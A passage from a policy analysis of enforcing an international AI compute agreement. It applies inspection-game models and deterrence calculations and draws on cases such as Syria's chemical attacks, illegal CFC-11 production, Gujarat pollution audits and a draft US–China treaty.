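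Each side has to be unpredictable. If the inspectors always visited in the first half, the developer would wait until the second half to cheat, and if they always saved the visit, the developer would cheat in the first. If the inspectors visit in the first half with probability p, an honest first half is worth p to the developer on average, and cheating in the first half is worth (1 − p) − 2p, or 1 − 3p. The two are equal when p is 1/4.

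The same reasoning gives q, the probability that the developer cheats in the first half. The inspectors' expected loss is (1 − q) + 0.5q if they visit in the first half and q if they save the visit, and these are equal when q is 2/3. At these probabilities neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, which game theorists call an *equilibrium*. The developer also cheats in the second half if it started honestly and the visit has already taken place. This adds 1/3 × 1/4 to the 2/3, so it cheats in three years out of four.

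### Why inspectors should announce their plan

Now suppose the inspectors publicly commit to visiting in the first half with a probability just above 1/4. The developer then does better by staying honest in the first half, and cheats in the second half only if they have already visited. Cheating falls from three years in four to about one in four, and the inspectors' average loss falls from 0.67 to 0.25, while the developer's average payoff stays at about 0.25.

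Without a commitment, inspectors who believed that the developer would be honest in the first half would save their visit for later, and the developer could then cheat in the first half without risk. Only frequent cheating would give the inspectors a reason to visit early. A binding plan improves on this by keeping the chance of an early visit high even when nobody is cheating.

The inspectors announce the odds of an inspection but keep the dates secret. They must also be unable to change the odds later, so Maschler's version uses a roulette wheel, which lets the other side confirm the odds. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds that announcing procedures in advance can induce compliance even when inspections sometimes produce false alarms.

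Under a fixed quota, the developer is still free to cheat once the inspectors have used their last visit. The Soviet and American proposals of 1963 both had this weakness. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an average frequency of inspections and use a public random draw. In the two-period example, suppose a separate draw in each half-year gives a 35% chance of a visit, whatever happened earlier. Cheating in either half is then worth 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05, so the developer never cheats. The inspectors make 0.7 visits a year on average, fewer than under the quota, but they would need the budget and the right to visit twice in about one year in eight.

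Some violations, such as diverting chips from a declared cluster month after month, become more valuable the longer they continue. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) analyses a site that inspectors always check fully at the end of the year. Without earlier visits, a violator that gains the same amount each quarter can do so for four quarters, so the penalty must exceed four quarters' gain to deter it. One well-timed random visit cuts the average time to detection to 5.5 months and the necessary penalty to 1.8 quarters' gain. Two visits cut the penalty to 1.3 quarters' gain and three cut it to 1, so most of the reduction comes from the first visit.

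To get this result, the inspectors visit after the first quarter with probability 1/3, after the second with probability 1/2 and after the third with probability 1/6. These probabilities do not depend on the size of the gain or the penalty, which is useful for verifying compute declarations because inspectors will not know what a hidden run is worth to a developer.

Inspectors need to know what a declarer would gain from a false declaration to say whether their inspections deter anyone. Avenhaus and Krieger report a dispute at the IAEA over whether a fixed chance of detection was enough to deter states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett said that officials were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". A compute agreement would face the same difficulty, because a detection rate that deters a cloud company worried about its customers might not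 deter a defence ministry.

### The steps after detection

In these games the penalty follows automatically once inspectors find a violation. When the inspection body may not assign blame, two more things have to happen. Someone must identify the right party, and someone must be willing to act. The condition for deterrence becomes:

penalty > gain ÷ (chance of detection × chance of naming the right party × chance that anyone acts)

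Each chance assumes that the step before it succeeded. All the values in the table are illustrative.

| Case | Detection | Right party named | Someone acts | All three | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences are certain | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.1 × gain |
| False declaration | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 3.9 × gain |
| Undeclared run, easily detected | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.135 | 7.4 × gain |
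| Undeclared run at a small hidden site | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 22 × gain |

When a false declaration is detected, the right party will almost certainly be named, because it signed the form. Perfect detection and identification would lower the penalty needed to deter one only from 3.9 to 3.3 times the gain. Doubling the chance that anyone acts, from 0.3 to 0.6, would instead lower it to 1.9 times the gain. Whether a false declaration is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how likely anyone is to act on it.

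For the easily detected undeclared run, doubling either the chance of naming the right party or the chance of action would lower the required penalty from 7.4 to 3.7 times the gain. Doubling both would lower it to 1.9 times. An attribution team like the OPCW's would therefore add much more deterrence against undeclared runs than against false declarations. At a small hidden site, even doubling both chances would leave the required penalty at 5.6 times the gain, because inspectors would still miss most runs.

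The three chances also affect one another. Governments are less likely to act when the evidence about the culprit is weak, so better attribution would probably raise the chance of action too. Doubt about the cause of a false declaration has a similar effect, even though everyone knows who filed it. If a developer can plausibly blame a faulty power meter, some governments will use this as a reason to do nothing.

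Delaying the penalty also weakens deterrence. If a developer gives a penalty five years away half the weight of an immediate one, the figure for a false declaration rises from 3.9 to 7.8. The penalty must also fall on the party that gains. If a ministry orders a hidden run and only the company is penalized, the ministry may still consider the run worthwhile.

Under EU rules for providers of general-purpose models, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. With the chances in the false-declaration row, the expected fine is about €154 million. A false declaration worth €200 million to the company would therefore pay, even though the maximum fine is three times as large.

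### Several suspects and uncertain evidence

The chance of naming the right party depends partly on how the suspects behave. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this for cyberattacks, with several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity, and it decides whether to attack. The defender then sees a signal, which may show nothing, be a false alarm, or fit one suspect better than another. The defender gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough who attacked.

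An attacker in this model compares its gain with how much attacking increases its chance of punishment. Punishing honest parties by mistake therefore weakens deterrence. If a false declaration leads to a penalty 26% of the time and an honest one 5% of the time, lying raises the chance of a penalty by only 21 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed about 4.8 times the gain to deter it.

The model's main result is that one suspect's aggression encourages the others. Suppose that inspectors find traces of an undeclared run that fit company A twice as well as company B. If both companies were equally likely to cheat, there is a 67% chance that A is the culprit. If B becomes three times as likely to cheat as A, that chance falls to 40%. A government that acts only when it is at least 60% sure would punish A in the first case but not in the second, so cheating becomes safer for A even though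 the evidence is the same.

This encouragement has a limit, because suspicion depends on how the suspects compare. If A also starts to cheat more often, it becomes more suspect again. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always has exactly one equilibrium. Still, governments cannot safely watch only the most aggressive party, since others can cheat while suspicion falls on it.

Violators may also create misleading evidence. American authorities say Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack computers during the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, attackers prefer to imitate a party that is already aggressive or whose attacks are easy to recognise. A violator might similarly carry out a hidden training run through customer accounts linked to a company with a record of smuggling chips.

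### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Better detection does not always reduce cheating. The table lists the cases that Baliga and colleagues identify, with possible equivalents for compute.

| Change in the evidence | Effect on cheating | Possible equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting more violations by a clearly identifiable party | Cannot raise it | Closer checks on declared runs |
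| Fewer false alarms | Cannot raise it | Better reference data on hardware faults |
| More detection, with identification unchanged | Cannot raise it | Larger random samples of chips |
| Missing a violation that would otherwise have looked like someone else's | Cannot raise it | Ignoring customer records that often name the wrong company |
| Detecting more violations that look like someone else's | Can raise it | Finding rented clusters with misleading tenant records |
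| Adding conclusive proof in some cases when weaker evidence already led to action | Can raise it | A forensic test that succeeds only occasionally |

One of their examples shows how extra detection can fail. A defender faces two possible attackers and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Initially, it misses a third of the first attacker's attacks but can identify enough of the rest to deter some attacks by both. A better sensor then detects all the first attacker's attacks, but makes the newly detected ones look like the second attacker's work.

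The defender can no longer trust evidence against the second attacker, so it stops retaliating on that evidence. The second attacker then attacks at every opportunity, which lowers the defender's confidence in evidence against the first attacker from 76% to 62%. The defender then stops retaliating altogether, and both attackers attack whenever they can.

Another example has only one possible attacker, so the defender is unsure only whether an attack took place. The defender sees an alarm after 75% of attacks and in 25% of cases without one, and it retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure there was an attack. The attacker attacks a quarter of the time. The defender's detection then improves, so that an attack produces conclusive proof 25% of the time and an ambiguous alarm 50% of the time. The false alarm rate stays at 25%.

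The attacker now attacks a third of the time. When conclusive proof is possible, its absence makes an ambiguous alarm look more like a mistake, so the defender is more reluctant to act on it. In compute verification, a reliable forensic test could have the same effect if governments began to excuse every discrepancy the test did not confirm.

A commitment made in advance solves this problem. In the example, the attacker gains a third of what it would lose from retaliation. Retaliating after every proof raises the attacker's chance of punishment by only 25 percentage points. If the defender also commits to retaliating after slightly more than a third of ambiguous alarms, the attacker has no reason to attack. Before the new test, the defender would have had to commit to retaliating after more than two-thirds of alarms. The new test therefore halves the number of mistaken punishments that deterrence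 involves, provided the defender has committed itself.

Baliga and colleagues show more generally that a defender that can commit in advance deters every attacker at least as well as one that decides afterwards. If strong evidence is common enough to deter on its own, the committed defender may do best to retaliate less after weak evidence than it would without committing, because most of the remaining alarms will be false. They also find that the defender should concentrate extra retaliation on the attackers that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive.

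In the model, giving the defender a more damaging response never weakens deterrence, but adding a milder one can, because the defender may use the milder response when it would otherwise have chosen a stronger one.

### Which assumptions fit a two-country agreement

An agreement between the United States and China changes some of these results. If each government answers for every company based on its territory, there is only one suspect when one side accuses the other, so no rival can hide behind another and misidentification disappears. False alarms and missed violations remain. So does the danger that an occasional conclusive test will make governments ignore weaker evidence, because the example that shows this danger has only one attacker.

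If the agreement does not make governments answerable in this way, the results for several suspects apply again. A hidden cluster in a third country might belong to either party, to a company acting alone or to a government outside the agreement. Suspicion of one would then make the others less likely to be blamed.

The model's treatment of retaliation fits false declarations less well. Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender always gains something by punishing a party it knows to be guilty, and deliberately leave out the problem of making threats credible. Credibility is the main problem with false declarations, because governments may know exactly who lied and still prefer to protect a trade deal or a summit. If governments would not act on better attribution, it would improve deterrence less than the model predicts.

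The model also treats attackers and defenders as separate parties and covers only one round. The United States and China, however, would each be a possible violator and a possible accuser, year after year. Each would have to consider how the other might respond to an accusation, but each would also have a future relationship to lose.

### After detection

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued for studying responses to violations before inspectors had found any. In a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gain. He developed the argument in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article in Foreign Affairs. Roberts (2001) quotes the article at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.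 Iklé warned that a violator may expect to discourage, avoid or absorb any reaction.

Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. *Restorative* measures return the injured country to the position it would have held without the agreement. They are weak deterrents because the violator risks little. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation and the response only cancels the gain, the violator still has a 10% chance of keeping the gain and loses nothing if caught. Iklé called this "heads you lose, tails we're even". *Punitive* measures go further. The injured country concludes that its rival is hostile, gives up its own restraint and spends more on arms, so the violator may end up worse off than if it had never cheated.

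Punitive measures also burden the country that takes them, which must pay for extra arms and accept a greater risk of an arms race. Iklé therefore doubted that governments would follow through. They might not want to endanger other policies that seemed more important than a violation that had already happened. He also expected political and economic sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and thought world opinion was weak because people forget quickly.

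Roberts adds that members of a large treaty may not feel threatened by a distant violation. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had shown little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian members had shown little in restoring Iraq's. A response should therefore be more likely in a two-country agreement, where the injured party is the violator's main rival.

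Iklé's punitive response also suggests that deterrence need not rely on official findings. A government that believes its rival has hidden a training run can stop declaring its own runs the next day, without an attribution team or a vote. If this reaction is painful enough, a body that establishes facts but assigns no blame could still deter false declarations.

The harm from ending the agreement depends on how much each side values it. Suppose hiding one run a year is worth 1 to each government, and a year of its rival's declarations is worth 1.5. If the agreement ends, each side can hide its runs but loses the other's declarations, so each gets 1 a year instead of 1.5. A government that expected the agreement to last another four years would lose 2. If its rival has a 90% chance of discovering the hidden run and ending the agreement, the expected loss is 1.8, which is more than the gain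 of 1, so honesty is the better choice. With only one year left, the expected loss is 0.45, so cheating is the better choice.

The injured government also loses 0.5 a year if it ends the agreement, so it will be tempted to accept a weak excuse. It must avoid reacting to false alarms too. If each side files ten honest declarations a year and a check wrongly flags 5% of them, each side's declarations have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm a year. If either government ended the agreement at the first alarm about the other's declarations, the agreement would last less than two years on average, which is too short for the threat of losing it to deter anyone.

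A fact-finding body can prevent this without naming anyone. If a second, independent check must also flag a declaration, and it too has a 5% error rate, the chance of a false alarm from each side falls to about 2.5% a year. Honest parties could then expect the agreement to last about 20 years. The body's reports would make a government's private reaction more accurate and therefore more believable as a threat.

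This argument is strongest for false declarations, where both governments know whose declaration was wrong. It is weaker for an undeclared training run by an unknown operator, because ending the agreement might punish a government that had done nothing wrong.

### When no penalty is large enough

All these calculations assume that some penalty can outweigh the gain. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, an attacker who stands to gain more than it would lose from retaliation will attack even if punishment is certain. Daley writes in War on the Rocks that a lasting, decisive lead in AI may be possible, and such a lead could be a gain of this size.

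Even a small chance of such a lead can greatly raise the penalty needed for deterrence. Suppose a hidden run has a 99% chance of an ordinary gain of 1 and a 1% chance of a decisive lead worth 1,000. The average gain is then about 11. If the chance of detection is 90% and detection always leads to a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed about 12 times the ordinary gain. With the chances for an easily detected undeclared run, it would have to exceed about 81 times that gain.

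Threatening larger penalties may not help, because a decisive lead could also protect the violator from them. Other governments would be less willing to sanction a country that had become far more powerful, so the chance of punishment would fall as the gain from violating rose. Penalties imposed after the model is finished are therefore poorly suited to this case.

Stopping the run before it finishes would work better because it removes the gain. If inspectors and governments together could halt nine hidden runs in ten, the average gain in the example would fall from 11 to 1.1, before any penalty. This is easier for chips that inspectors can already reach. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 38,600 H100s, at the utilisation Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, would take almost three months, so inspectors checking the chips monthly would have at least two chances to find it before it finished, but no chance if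 they hadn't discovered the site.

Any lead might also be temporary. A government that expected rivals to catch up within months would value a hidden run much less, and the ordinary calculation would apply again. But if a laboratory and its government later came to believe that the next run would be decisive, an agreement that had deterred them for years could stop doing so, even if the inspections had not changed.

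## What happened elsewhere when violations were found

Nobody has yet caught a violator of a compute agreement, so evidence on how violators react must come from other fields. Two cases involve treaties: chemical attacks in Syria and the illegal production of a gas that destroys the ozone layer. The rest of the evidence comes from factories and workplaces, where economists could compare similar groups that regulators had treated differently.

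### Syria: counting attacks

*Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) lists 336 chemical attacks in Syria between December 2012 and April 2018, accepted from 498 reports. It attributes about 98% of them to government forces and the rest to Islamic State. The table sorts the attacks by what international investigators could do at the time.

| Period | Investigators' powers | Attacks | Attacks per month |
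|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 to 28 April 2014 | No standing mission | 64 | 4.0 |
| 29 April 2014 to 6 August 2015 | Establish facts only | 148 | 9.7 |
| 7 August 2015 to 24 August 2016 | Panel could name violators but had not yet done so | 32 | 2.5 |
| 25 August 2016 to 17 November 2017 | Panel had named the government | 69 | 4.7 |
| 18 November 2017 to 7 April 2018 | Establish facts only, after Russia's veto | 23 | 5.0 |
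| 14 April 2018 to January 2019 | Establish facts, then a new mandate to name; American, British and French strikes on 14 April | 0 | 0 |

When the UN Security Council debated the panel's first renewal in 2016, the United States argued that the panel had reduced the number of attacks, according to Al-Bab. The table gives that claim some support, since attacks fell by about three-quarters after the Council created the panel. But the rate nearly doubled after the panel named the government. The battle for Aleppo explains part of this rise, because 28 of the 69 attacks took place in Aleppo province, though the rate also roughly doubled elsewhere in the country. The overall rate hardly changed when the panel closed.

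These figures cannot isolate the effect of attribution, because there is no similar case without a panel to compare with. Attacks also rose and fell with the fighting. Government forces carried out 58 chlorine attacks during the rebel offensive in Idlib between March and June 2015, and without them the rate in the first fact-finding period would have been 5.9 a month instead of 9.7. Less than two months after the Council created the panel, Russia's air force joined the war, which gave the government another way to bomb rebel towns. Reporting also improved over the years, so the early counts probably miss more attacks than the later ones.

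The list does show that naming the Syrian government did not stop its chemical attacks. In February 2017 Western governments proposed sanctions based on the panel's findings, and Russia and China vetoed them. Within five weeks of the veto, the Syrian air force used sarin twice at Ltamenah and once at Khan Shaykhun.

Military strikes came much faster than official attribution. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base on 7 April 2017, three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun and more than six months before the panel reported who was responsible. The list has 66 attacks in the year before that strike, six of them with sarin. It has 41 in the following year, up to and including the attack on Douma, and none involved sarin. The Syrian government seems to have concluded that sarin would bring a military response and chlorine usually would not.

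The list of chemical attacks has no entries after the larger strikes of April 2018, and Schneider and Lütkefend conclude that the strikes restored deterrence. That is hard to establish because Douma had surrendered on 8 April, six days before the strikes, so the Syrian government had already won the battle in which it was using gas. The United States also accused it of another chlorine attack in May 2019. By May 2020 the researchers had accepted 349 attacks out of 519 reports (Lütkefend and Schneider 2020, *Methodology*), so the count was still changing.

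Little of this carries over directly to AI compute. Assad's government was fighting for survival, and few penalties could have outweighed that. Its choice of weapon is more relevant. Syria gave up its declared sarin stocks in 2013 and 2014 and turned to chlorine, a common industrial chemical that anyone can buy to purify water. Chlorine accounted for about 89% of all the attacks. A developer under a compute agreement could similarly switch to whatever the rules cover least, such as doing several runs just below the threshold or training on another model's outputs.

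### CFC-11: a violation in the air

CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. The members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to end CFC-11 production by 2010. Each government reports its own country's production, and by 2006 the reported world total was close to zero.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, showed that those reports could not be complete. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, but the stock in it shrinks, so without new production the concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year. Instead, the decline slowed by about half after 2012. Two other measurements pointed the same way:

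- The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres, which grows when northern countries emit more, widened by half.
- At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with other industrial gases that the wind carries from eastern Asia.

Montzka and colleagues estimated that annual CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 25%, or 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. They then tested innocent explanations. Changes in air circulation could account for up to half of the rise. Old foam would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier, which they thought improbable. Factories making other chemicals would have produced too little CFC-11 by accident to explain the rise. The team concluded that someone was probably producing it without reporting it. They pointed to eastern Asia but did not name a country.

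Their paper gave an amount, a margin of error, a list of rejected explanations and a rough location. A compute inspection body limited to fact-finding could publish the same kinds of findings about an undeclared run. In the summer of 2018, the *New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, went further and reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas. That November, the EIA published laboratory tests that found CFC-11 in foam samples from Chinese companies, as described in its *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs*.

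A year after the first paper, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced part of the global increase to eastern China. The study combined weather models with readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, where pollution from the Asian mainland passes overhead. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, or 40% to 60% of the global increase (Science News, *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*). Most of the rise came from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces (Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*). The measurements could not show which industry was responsible (University of Bristol, *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*). By 2021, no one had located the source of the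 rest of the increase.

### What China and the treaty members did

China's environment ministry rejected the 2019 findings but agreed to build a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. It had already begun enforcement. In UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), China told the other treaty members that the ministry had demolished two secret factories in July 2018. One stood behind a seafood-processing workshop and had no production records. The ministry destroyed a third factory in May 2019.

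Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about $200,000. The average fine was about 233,000 yuan, less than half the largest reward offered to informers, 500,000 yuan. In the summer of 2019, officials inspected another 656 companies. They tested products from 322 of them with portable detectors, which flagged products from 37. Laboratories were still checking those results when China reported in October.

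China also began to control the main raw material, carbon tetrachloride. From June 2019 the ministry kept supervisors at all 16 plants that produced it as a by-product, and it ordered such plants to install meters that continuously record their output. Watching 16 plants is much easier than watching every foam manufacturer, just as recording chips at a few factories is easier than searching for hidden data centres.

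The violation then largely stopped. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reports that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, returning to their 2008–2012 level. It attributes about 60% of the drop, plus or minus 30 percentage points, to eastern China. The decline was complete before the coronavirus pandemic closed factories.

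Montzka credits the publication of the evidence for the decline in CFC-11 emissions. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* quotes him as saying "We raised a red flag". The timing partly supports this. The difference in CFC-11 between the hemispheres began to shrink around the middle of 2018, soon after the first paper and the press reports but almost a year before the paper that traced the gas to China. Scientific attribution therefore cannot have started the decline, though it may have kept up the pressure. Production may also have been falling already, since emissions of two related chemicals in eastern China declined one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 did.

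The inspections found little. The factories in the ministry's report held about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11, while the region's annual emissions had risen by an estimated 7,000 tonnes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a stock is not a year's output, but Montzka and colleagues also note that the finds were small. Either the inspectors missed most of the producers, or many producers shut down when the crackdown began. The fall in emissions fits the second explanation better.

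The treaty's own bodies acted after the scientists and campaigners. In November 2018 the members asked for more information on emissions and monitoring, and called on one another to keep CFC-11 production shut down and share evidence of illegal production, according to EIA. A year later they were debating "whether impugning parties was a constructive way forward", according to IISD's *31st Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2019). At the same meeting the head of the treaty's secretariat praised China's efforts, and the members confirmed China for a two-year term on the committee that examines possible non-compliance. Japan said the emissions had called the treaty's credibility into question. Members were still discussing how to strengthen the treaty's institutions years later, according to EIA (2025).

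China's reaction is encouraging for a compute agreement, but it depended on conditions that may not hold for AI. The violators were private firms making a cheap product that had legal substitutes. The Chinese government gained little from these firms and had the police and inspectors to close them down. A government might react the same way if an AI company hid a training run from it, but it would have no reason to if it had ordered the run itself.

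CFC-11 also escapes into air that anyone can sample, and a training run leaves nothing comparable. The nearest equivalent is to compare the number of chips made worldwide with the number located, which would likewise reveal a shortfall without identifying who was responsible. The atmospheric evidence took more than five years to become public, far longer than a training run lasts. Stopping production also did not remove the gas already made. Montzka and colleagues estimate that foam made with illegal gas since 2010 held between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of it by the start of 2020, all of which can still leak, much as a copied model can stay in use.

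### Who pays the auditor

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment on honest reporting with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, and published it in 2013. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles from their chimneys, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors recorded many plants as just inside the limit.

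The study covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers changed the system in several ways at once:

- They assigned auditors at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop that came mostly from the worst polluters.

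The researchers made all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It also depended on a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so an honest report had consequences. Its central finding should still apply well to compute, because an auditor who relies on the audited company for the next contract has the same incentive to find nothing wrong. The American companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire their own external auditors.

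In Gujarat, only about one in eight violations reached the regulator through the ordinary auditors. If auditors of compute declarations similarly reported only 12% of the false ones they noticed, the penalty needed in the earlier example would rise from 3.9 times the gain to more than 30 times. Choosing auditors at random and repeating some of their work would be far cheaper than raising penalties that much.

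### When more inspections change little

The same four economists ran a larger experiment with the regulator, published in 2018. The regulator roughly doubled the number of inspections at a randomly chosen half of 960 plants. It had to assign the extra visits at random instead of deciding where to send inspectors, and compliance rose only slightly.

The extra visits found violations, but few extreme ones, and the regulator kept its heavy penalties for extreme violators. When the regulator chose where to go, half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. From a model fitted to the results, Duflo and colleagues estimated that a visit the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

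The Gujarat result is not an argument against sampling declared chips at random, though it seems to contradict the inspection games, in which unpredictable visits deter best. A chimney that pollutes this month will usually pollute next month, so a regulator who knows the plants can guess where to look, and the plant cannot easily avoid the visit. But a developer hiding a single training run would choose the time and place with the inspectors' habits in mind.

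The lesson about penalties applies more directly to compute declarations. Doubling inspections does little if the authority ignores most of what inspectors find. The earlier calculation showed the same weakness in deterring false declarations, and Gujarat is a real example of it.

### Press releases that name workplaces

In a 2020 study, the economist Matthew Johnson measured the effect of naming violators. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers with serious violations, generally when the fines in a case reached about $40,000. Companies fined just above or just below that amount were much alike, but only those above it were likely to appear in the local news. Johnson compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces near the companies in each group.

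Workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of a named company went on to have 73% fewer violations than those near a company just below the line for being named, and they also had fewer injuries. The companies on both sides of the line had paid similar fines, so the difference came from publicity. Johnson estimates that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared how their workers would respond, for instance by demanding better conditions or leaving.

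The study measured how others behaved after the agency named a violator, which is the effect a compute regime would most want. But the agency's findings were about ordinary companies under a single government, and nobody nearby could dismiss them as a rival power's propaganda. The response faded with distance, though distance would matter less to the few companies that train the largest models, because they all follow the same news. Publicity may have some force against an AI company because its researchers can change jobs easily, but a government ministry running a secret project has much less to fear from its staff.

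In a nationwide experiment in China that Mark Buntaine and colleagues published in 2024, volunteers complained about companies that had broken pollution limits. When they complained to the regulator publicly on social media, violations fell by 62%. Private complaints about the same kinds of company had a smaller effect. Both kinds of complaint identified the violator to the regulator, so the difference came from publicity, apparently because officials worked harder on cases that other people could see.

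Neither experiment tested a public report that does not name the violator, which is the option left to a fact-finding body. The first CFC-11 paper came closest, but journalists added names within weeks. Whether such a report deters anyone if the violator stays unnamed remains untested.

### Where the cases agree and clash

The accused party's own figures were of little use in any of these cases. Syria's declarations left out weapons, reported CFC-11 production stayed near zero while emissions rose, and Gujarat's auditors reported the numbers their clients wanted. The CFC-11 case and the audit experiment began to improve with measurements that the violators did not control. A compute agreement that relied on developers' own logs would have the same problem as the Gujarat regulator before the experiment, because the regulated parties would control the figures.

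The cases also suggest that a finding has an effect when someone with power over the violator acts on it. China could close its factories, the Indian regulator could shut a plant, and American employers needed their workers. For years nobody who had power over the Syrian government was willing to use it. For compute, this matters more than whether inspectors or a separate team name the violator. A company training a model without its government's knowledge resembles the foam makers, and a fact-finding report to the right government might be enough to stop it. A state that hides its own training run resembles Syria, and an official finding would probably change little unless another government responded.

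The evidence on the effects of naming violators is mixed. Publicity had large effects on American workplaces and Chinese polluters, but the panel that named Syria's government had no effect visible in the attack counts. The CFC-11 case is intermediate. Scientists had identified only a region when China acted, but the press had already identified Chinese companies. The difference may be that naming has little effect unless an audience can punish the named party, but five cases from such different fields are too few to establish that.

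The cases also differ in how quickly a response was needed. CFC-11 emissions fell within about a year of the first public evidence, and the delay before that evidence did lasting but limited damage. The missile strikes on Syria came after its government had already won the battle for Douma.

These cases are a biased sample, because researchers can only study violations that somebody found. They provide little evidence about companies and governments that considered cheating and decided against it, or that cheated and have not been caught.

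## Choosing responses that do not wait for a named culprit

Findings seem to matter mainly when someone with power over the violator acts on them. Drafters can attach consequences to facts that inspectors can establish, such as a gap between two figures or a missed reply, so that nobody has to name a culprit first. Each rule in the table removes one obstacle to acting on a detected violation.

| Rule | Obstacle it removes | How a party could abuse it | Cost of a false alarm |
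|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic steps after a measured discrepancy | No government wants to make the accusation | Tampering with a rival's meters to stop its work | Inspectors' time, or idle chips |
| Burden of explanation on the declaring party | Inspectors cannot tell error from deceit | Asking endless questions to learn secrets | Staff time, and trouble for a party that lost its records |
| Host government answers for all compute on its territory | Investigators cannot show who ordered the run | Renting chips in a rival's country to get it blamed | A government pays for a tenant's deception |
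| Raw evidence to every party | The accused blocks an official finding | Espionage | Secrets that nobody can take back |
| Deadline for governments to decide | Governments postpone a response | Stalling until time runs out | A hasty penalty |
| Partial penalties for repeated ambiguity | No single discrepancy is clear enough to punish | Treating the penalty as the price of cheating | A small charge on honest developers |

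### Who can block a response

The most detailed draft is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a ban instead of a warning system. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that tracks chips and monitors their use.

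When one party raises a concern about another, the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify. The first party can then turn to the Council, which may order extra monitoring, make a party give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the Council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Either could also refuse a challenge inspection on its own territory, or veto an order from the technical body to switch off the country's own chips.

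The draft still gives each of the two governments some power to act without the other's consent. A run above 10²² FLOP cannot start until American and Chinese on-site inspectors have both approved it in writing, so an objection from either side is enough to block it. The technical body must pass everything it receives to both governments. A government with credible evidence of a dangerous violation may also act alone, normally starting with sanctions and using sabotage, chip seizure or military strikes only as a last resort. The Council reviews such action only afterwards. A false alarm that led to these last-resort measures could start a war, which is a strong reason to add milder steps that neither government can block.

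In the reference case that Daley describes in War on the Rocks, the two governments define a significant breach and its consequences beforehand, so they don't have to vote when one of them is accused. Defining a breach in advance works only if a meter or a clock can show that it happened. Governments would have to argue about what "a serious understatement" means, but not about "a measured total more than 30% above the declared one, confirmed by two independent methods".

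Existing US-China arrangements offer no model. The two countries' AI dialogue and incident channel have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor their November understanding on human control of military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

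### Automatic steps

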